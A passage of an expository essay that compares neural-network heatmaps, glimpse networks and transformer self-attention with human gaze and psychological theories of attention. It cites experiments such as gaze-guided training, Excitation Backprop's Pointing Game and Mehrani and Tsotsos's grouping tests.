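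*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (2022) compared language models' attention weights with the eye movements of people reading for a purpose, such as judging whether a review was positive. Training the models further on the same task did not bring their weights closer to the readers' gaze. A separate test, which reduced the input, measured how faithfully the weights reflected what the models relied on, rather than how closely they resembled gaze. More concentrated weights were more faithful.

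Reading has a bias similar to the centre bias, because readers often skip short, common words whatever their task. A map based only on word length would therefore partly match their gaze. A fair comparison has to test whether attention weights predict gaze better than such a map does.

### Training networks on human maps

If a network's heatmaps do not match where people look, developers can train the network until they do. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes an attempt to induce human attention biases in vision transformers to make them easier to interpret. Whether this kind of training changes what a network relies on depends partly on what the developers alter.

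van Dyck, Denzler and Gruber (2022), in *Guiding visual attention in deep convolutional neural networks*, altered the training photographs. For one group of networks, they blurred the parts that people had looked at least, about 76 per cent of each image. For another, they blurred the parts that people had looked at most, about 24 per cent. They then compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with gaze on new, unblurred photographs:

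| Training photographs | Accuracy | Median match with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.3% | 0.24 |
| Parts people ignored blurred | 82.2% | 0.23 |
| Parts people looked at blurred | 81.1% | 0.10 |

The match between heatmaps and where people look is measured as a correlation on a slightly stretched scale. Keeping the parts people looked at did not improve the match, but blurring them made it worse, especially for animals and people. Heatmaps from networks trained without clear faces also marked faces less.

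The researchers acknowledge that their method may have "merely cosmetic effects". They retrained only AlexNet's final layer, while Grad-CAM uses activation maps from an earlier layer, which they had frozen. Training could therefore change how much each activation map contributed to the heatmap, but not what the filters in that earlier layer responded to. The fall in accuracy shows that the network's outputs changed, but doesn't show that the network relied on different parts of the image.

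Lai and colleagues trained attention modules on gaze maps. These modules weight the network's features, so changing the map changes what later layers receive. For a VGG network that outlines the most noticeable objects in an image, training on gaze raised the F-measure, an accuracy score, from 0.780 to 0.797. Using real gaze maps in place of the modules' maps raised it to 0.805. These gains are expected because the task is to find what people notice.

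The benefit of gaze training did not carry over to recognising actions in film clips, where scores were the same with and without it (0.707 in one version of the network). In one test on sports videos, accuracy fell from 0.787 to 0.617, but that test had only 47 videos. Lai and colleagues still recommend training on gaze because it would make networks easier to explain. It would do so only if the new maps also showed more accurately what affects the output. Features at one place can contain information from the surrounding pixels, so blocking the features over a watermark may not block all information about it.

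Fel and colleagues added a penalty to the gradient itself:

training loss = classification error + λ × mismatch between gradient and human map + penalty on large weights

The constant λ sets how much the mismatch counts. The program measures the mismatch at several levels of blur and focuses on the most important areas. Four networks, including a vision transformer, were more accurate and more similar to people than versions trained only to classify. This is better evidence of a real change than a new heatmap would be, because the gradient measures how the network responds to small changes in its input.

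But because of saturation, a network can depend on a watermark even if the gradient there is zero. The penalty would then have no effect, and painting out the watermark would still change the network's answer.

Training on human maps can therefore change what a network relies on, but a closer match between the maps does not show that it has. A researcher can test for a change by altering the parts of the image that people ignore and comparing the effects on the output before and after training. If removing the watermark changes the label as often as it did before, the network still relies on the watermark as much, even if its heatmap now matches the human maps more closely.

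## Does a neural network attend in the psychologist's sense?

A close match between heatmaps and gaze maps would invite a further conclusion, that the network itself attends as a person does. In full, the argument is:

1. A heatmap resembles a gaze map.
2. A gaze map shows where a person attended.
3. So a heatmap shows where the network attended.

The first premise holds for some heatmaps but not others. The second is roughly right, although a gaze map leaves out covert attention. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, explains that only the fovea, a small area of the retina, gives sharp vision, so each eye movement is a choice about where to use a limited resource. A gaze map reflects attention because it records those choices.

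Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Henderson's meaning maps also resemble gaze maps, but an average of people's ratings does not attend to anything. The layout of the photograph can explain a heatmap's resemblance to a gaze map as well as similar processing can, so the resemblance is not good evidence that the network attends. To find out whether it does, we have to examine how it processes an image.

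### What an ordinary classifier lacks

Lindsay defines attention as "the flexible control of limited computational resources". This definition fits the criteria from the psychologists' experiments: limited capacity, a gain for the selected item with a loss for the others, and an effect on what the system does next.

A standard convolutional classifier runs its filters over every patch of an image, so it does the same number of multiplications for a blank wall as for a crowded street. Extra objects may well make it less accurate, though, because units in the late layers respond to large areas where two objects can interfere, much as two bars did for the neuron in V4. The monkey's search for one bar largely removed that interference, but an ordinary classifier has no way to do the same, because its weights are fixed after training and signals pass through it once, from input to output.

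A classifier selects in a loose sense, since it responds strongly to a bird's head and hardly at all to the sky. A sieve selects in the same sense when it separates stones from sand. But the classifier treats the same picture the same way every time, and it does not take resources from one part of the picture to use them on another.

An analyst computes the heatmap after the network has produced its answer, so the heatmap does not supply what is missing. But a program could crop the photograph to the area where the heatmap is brightest, enlarge that area and run the network again. The heatmap would then determine which pixels received more detailed processing, and the program and network together would meet at least the third criterion.

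### Networks that take glimpses

Some networks select parts of an image as they process it. *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih et al., 2014) describes one whose sensor never takes in the whole scene. At each step, the sensor extracts a few patches centred on one location, sharp in the middle and coarser further out, like the human retina. The network combines this glimpse with its record of earlier ones and outputs the location of the next. Training rewards it for correct answers.

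This network meets the criteria much better. The sensor limits its capacity, more detail at one location means less detail elsewhere, and each glimpse affects both the next location and the final label. Lindsay compares this design to overt attention, and it is the closest parallel to eye movements among the systems discussed here.

In a later design, described in *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention* (2014), one component supplies contextual information that helps select the glimpse locations. This information can't reach the part of the network that classifies objects. The component therefore has a role like that of a saliency map in the brain.

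Selection of this kind is useful mainly when resources are short. *A Probabilistic Hard Attention Model For Sequentially Observed Scenes* (2021) trained its networks to use seven glimpses and then allowed them up to 49, enough for the paper's proposed model to cover the entire image. Even with the best number of glimpses, that model was less accurate than an ordinary convolutional network. The comparison was a little unfair, since the ordinary network had trained only on complete images. But the paper says that with enough time and computing power, one could collect many random glimpses and use a network without attention.

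It is less clear whether the glimpses are top-down. Mnih and colleagues call their network a "goal-directed agent", but it has only one task, fixed in training, so it can't pass Yarbus's test of changing the instructions. Past rewards shaped where it takes its glimpses, so a psychologist might reasonably attribute its choice of glimpses to selection history.

### Two meanings of "top-down"

Psychologists call attention top-down when a person's goal biases what they perceive. Engineers use the same term for a calculation that starts at a network's output layer and works back to the input. Every gradient heatmap is top-down in this second sense, whether or not the network has a goal.

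Tsotsos's selective tuning model of human attention combines the two senses. Signals first pass up through a pyramid of layers. A second pass then runs down from a chosen output unit, and at each layer the inputs to the winning unit compete. The model inhibits the losers so that signals from the attended item can travel up again with less interference. The downward pass therefore changes later processing, as the recordings from V4 would lead us to expect.

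Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, adapted this idea to produce heatmaps for classifiers. Instead of picking one winner at each layer, their method gives every input unit a probability of winning:

share of an input unit = (its activation × its weight) ÷ sum of (activation × weight) over all inputs with positive weights

Suppose the unit for "elephant" has three inputs. A trunk detector has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1, a leg detector has 2 and 0.5, and a stripe detector has 5 and −0.4. Multiplying activation by weight gives 3 for the trunk detector and 1 for the leg detector, so they get probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The stripe detector gets 0 because its weight is negative. The program repeats the calculation down through the layers and adds up the probabilities at each place.

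In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "elephant" still covered the zebra, a familiar problem with methods that pass on only positive amounts. To address this, Zhang and colleagues computed a second map for an imaginary "non-elephant" unit, whose weights have the opposite signs, and subtracted it from the first. The subtraction cancels the contributions of lower units that support both answers.

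They tested the maps with what they called the Pointing Game. The program receives the name of an object in the photograph, and it scores a hit if the map's highest point falls on that object. These are the average percentages of hits for one network, GoogleNet, on difficult photographs, where the object was small and the picture contained other kinds of object:

| Method | PASCAL VOC photographs | COCO photographs |
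|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 42.6 | 19.4 |
| Plain gradient | 61.4 | 36.3 |
| Excitation Backprop | 60.4 | 37.1 |
| Excitation Backprop with subtraction | 72.3 | 48.3 |

The subtraction clearly helps to locate objects, but that does not establish what the network relied on. Zhang and colleagues count it as a failure when the map for "sink" peaks on the tap, which often appears with a sink. If the classifier recognises sinks by their taps, however, that map correctly shows what the classifier relied on.

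### Is choosing a class like setting a task?

Zhang and colleagues say that the object's name "cues" their method, as if it were one of Posner's arrows. There is a real similarity to Yarbus's result, because the map changes with the chosen class even though the photograph stays the same.

But Posner's arrow appears before the target and changes how fast people respond to it. The class name enters the heatmap calculation after the network has processed the image. Choosing "elephant" therefore doesn't make the network better at detecting elephants or worse at detecting zebras, and all its activations and class scores stay the same. Choosing a class is more like recording a viewer's brain activity once and then analysing the recording twice, first for signs of the elephant and then for signs of the zebra, without giving the viewer a new task.

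Excitation Backprop keeps the downward pass of selective tuning but drops the inhibition that made selective tuning a model of attention. Cao and colleagues built a network that does adjust its own processing, using 10 to 50 forward and backward passes to favour a chosen class. When researchers used the maps to draw boxes around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 38.8 per cent for this network and 38.7 per cent for Excitation Backprop without subtraction. The maps located objects about equally well even though only Cao and colleagues' network changed its processing to suit the class, so a map's accuracy doesn't show whether the network attended.

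### Self-attention and grouping

A transformer's attention weights have a better claim to be called attention than a heatmap does, since the network itself uses them. Mehrani and Tsotsos still reject the name in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023). They argue that the query and key calculation measures how similar two patches are, and that each patch's vector then moves towards the vectors of the patches it matches, forming groups of similar patches. Gestalt psychologists described similar grouping in people, who see a row of red dots among blue ones as belonging together.

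Their first experiment used 1,800 images of small shapes in two groups that differed in one feature, such as hue or size. For each feature channel in the output of the attention step, they calculated:

grouping index = |average for group 1 − average for group 2| ÷ (average for group 1 + average for group 2)

If a channel gives red shapes 0.8 and blue shapes 0.2, the index is 0.6. In a standard vision transformer, the mean index was above 0.2 in every layer, which the researchers take as evidence of grouping. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the index ignores which group scores higher, so even random differences push it above zero. A simple red-detecting filter in a convolutional network could also score 0.6, and the researchers tested only transformers, so they have no comparison to rule this out.

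The second experiment tested for pop-out. Each display was a grid of 49 places, with one item that differed from the rest in colour, size or orientation. Mehrani and Tsotsos averaged the attention output into a single map and visited its peaks in order, masking each one. For a standard vision transformer, random choice would find the odd item within 100 steps about 40 per cent of the time, and most of the models' attention maps did no better than chance. On photographs, nearly all the models gave the odd object a lower peak than the objects around it.

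A person would spot many of these items immediately, so the modules evidently don't work like human bottom-up attention. But the networks were trained to classify photographs, which is unlikely to teach them to favour the odd one out, and averaging all the channels could hide a channel that did favour it. The experiment therefore shows only that the averaged maps lack this kind of selection.

Grouping is a fair description of many early layers but a poor one of many later layers. A network learns separate weights for queries and keys, so a patch's query can match patches quite unlike itself. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, examined 16 vision transformers using the same odd-one-out photographs. In most of them, patches in early layers gave most weight to patches of the same object, while patches in later layers gave more to the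 background and other objects. The pattern depended on training. One network trained to fill in missing pixels showed the opposite trend, which disappeared after further training on classification.

Grouping and attention are partly linked in people. Lindsay reports that attention can spread slowly through an object as a person mentally traces its parts, and that people may need attention to group the parts of an unfamiliar object. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) builds on this link. But a system that groups similar patches everywhere at once has not yet given any group priority over the others.

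Lindsay reached a similar conclusion about self-attention three years before Mehrani and Tsotsos, but for a different reason. In the earlier translation networks, the weights served the translation in progress, whereas self-attention mostly produces a better encoding of the input. She suggests that self-attention's closest counterpart in psychology is priming, where one stimulus changes how a person processes the next.

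### The best case for saying that some networks attend

Mehrani and Tsotsos also argue that goals can't affect a vision transformer because its signals pass only forwards. This is right for a classifier whose only input is an image, but not for every network without feedback, because a goal can arrive as another input. Lindsay describes a network by De Vries and colleagues that answers questions about pictures. The question changes the scale of whole feature maps in the part of the network that processes the image, so the network processes the same photograph differently when the question changes. This is much closer to Yarbus's result than choosing a class for a heatmap is.

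Other researchers have given trained classifiers a cue directly. Lindsay and Miller scaled units up or down according to what each one responds to, and reproduced several effects of human and animal attention when the network had to detect a named object. *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a method that leaves the original network intact and reconfigures it only when given a goal. The paper varies the strength of the attention to trace its benefits and costs.

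Suppose the cue "elephant" multiplies the activity of a network's trunk detectors by 1.3 and that of its stripe detectors by 0.7. In the same photograph, a half-hidden elephant becomes easier to detect and a zebra harder. Attention in the brain works in roughly this way, typically raising the firing rates of the relevant neurons by 20 to 30 per cent. The cued network favours some features over others, which changes its output and makes it worse at detecting other things. The case for calling this attention is weakest on limited capacity, because an engineer could often build a larger network instead. But the brain's limits also come from its size and energy supply, which could have been different, and people don't usually think this makes human attention less real.

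*Attention*, a taxonomy of the word's uses, distinguishes attention by a subject from attention by a subsystem or process. The experiments support only the second kind for these networks. That is enough to meet the psychologist's criteria even if no subject is attending, because those criteria don't include awareness.

### How rival theories change the answer

The philosopher Wayne Wu holds that attention is selection for action. A person usually faces many objects and could respond to each in many ways, so to act she has to connect one object with one response. There is experimental support for a link between attention and action. *No one knows what attention is* (Hommel, Chapman and colleagues, 2019) describes evidence that people preparing to grasp something get better at noticing an item of odd size, while people preparing to point get better at noticing one in an odd place.

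An ordinary classifier does not attend on Wu's view, because it never selects one object from several to act on. The glimpse network has a stronger claim to attend, provided that moving a sensor counts as an action and the network counts as an agent. Wu's theory is about agents, so a critic could accept the above description of how the glimpse network works and still deny that it attends.

Christopher Mole argues that attention is a way of doing something rather than a process. On his theory, someone performs a task attentively when none of the mental resources she could use for it, with understanding, are occupied with something else. A cook who is planning her holiday while chopping onions is not chopping attentively. If we ignored the requirement of understanding, a classifier with a single task would always be attentive, because it has no other task to occupy its resources. If we enforced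 the requirement, it would never be attentive. A heatmap is irrelevant in both cases, because attention in Mole's sense is a feature of how the whole task is performed and has no location in the picture.

Hommel and colleagues would drop the question. They list about a dozen abilities that researchers call attention, from ignoring distractions to doing two things at once, and think it very unlikely that one mechanism explains them all. *Attention as a Unitary Concept* defends a common core, which it defines as selection that favours some things at the expense of others to guide action. But it concludes that only about half of the word's current meanings fit this definition.

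Their other complaint also applies to heatmaps. Researchers use "attention" both for what they want to explain and for the explanation, which is circular. Suppose an engineer says that a network labelled a photograph "bird" because it attended to the head, and her only evidence is a heatmap computed from the score for "bird". The word "attended" then adds only the suggestion of a mechanism that nobody has found. If she says instead that covering the head lowers the score by four points, a colleague can check it.
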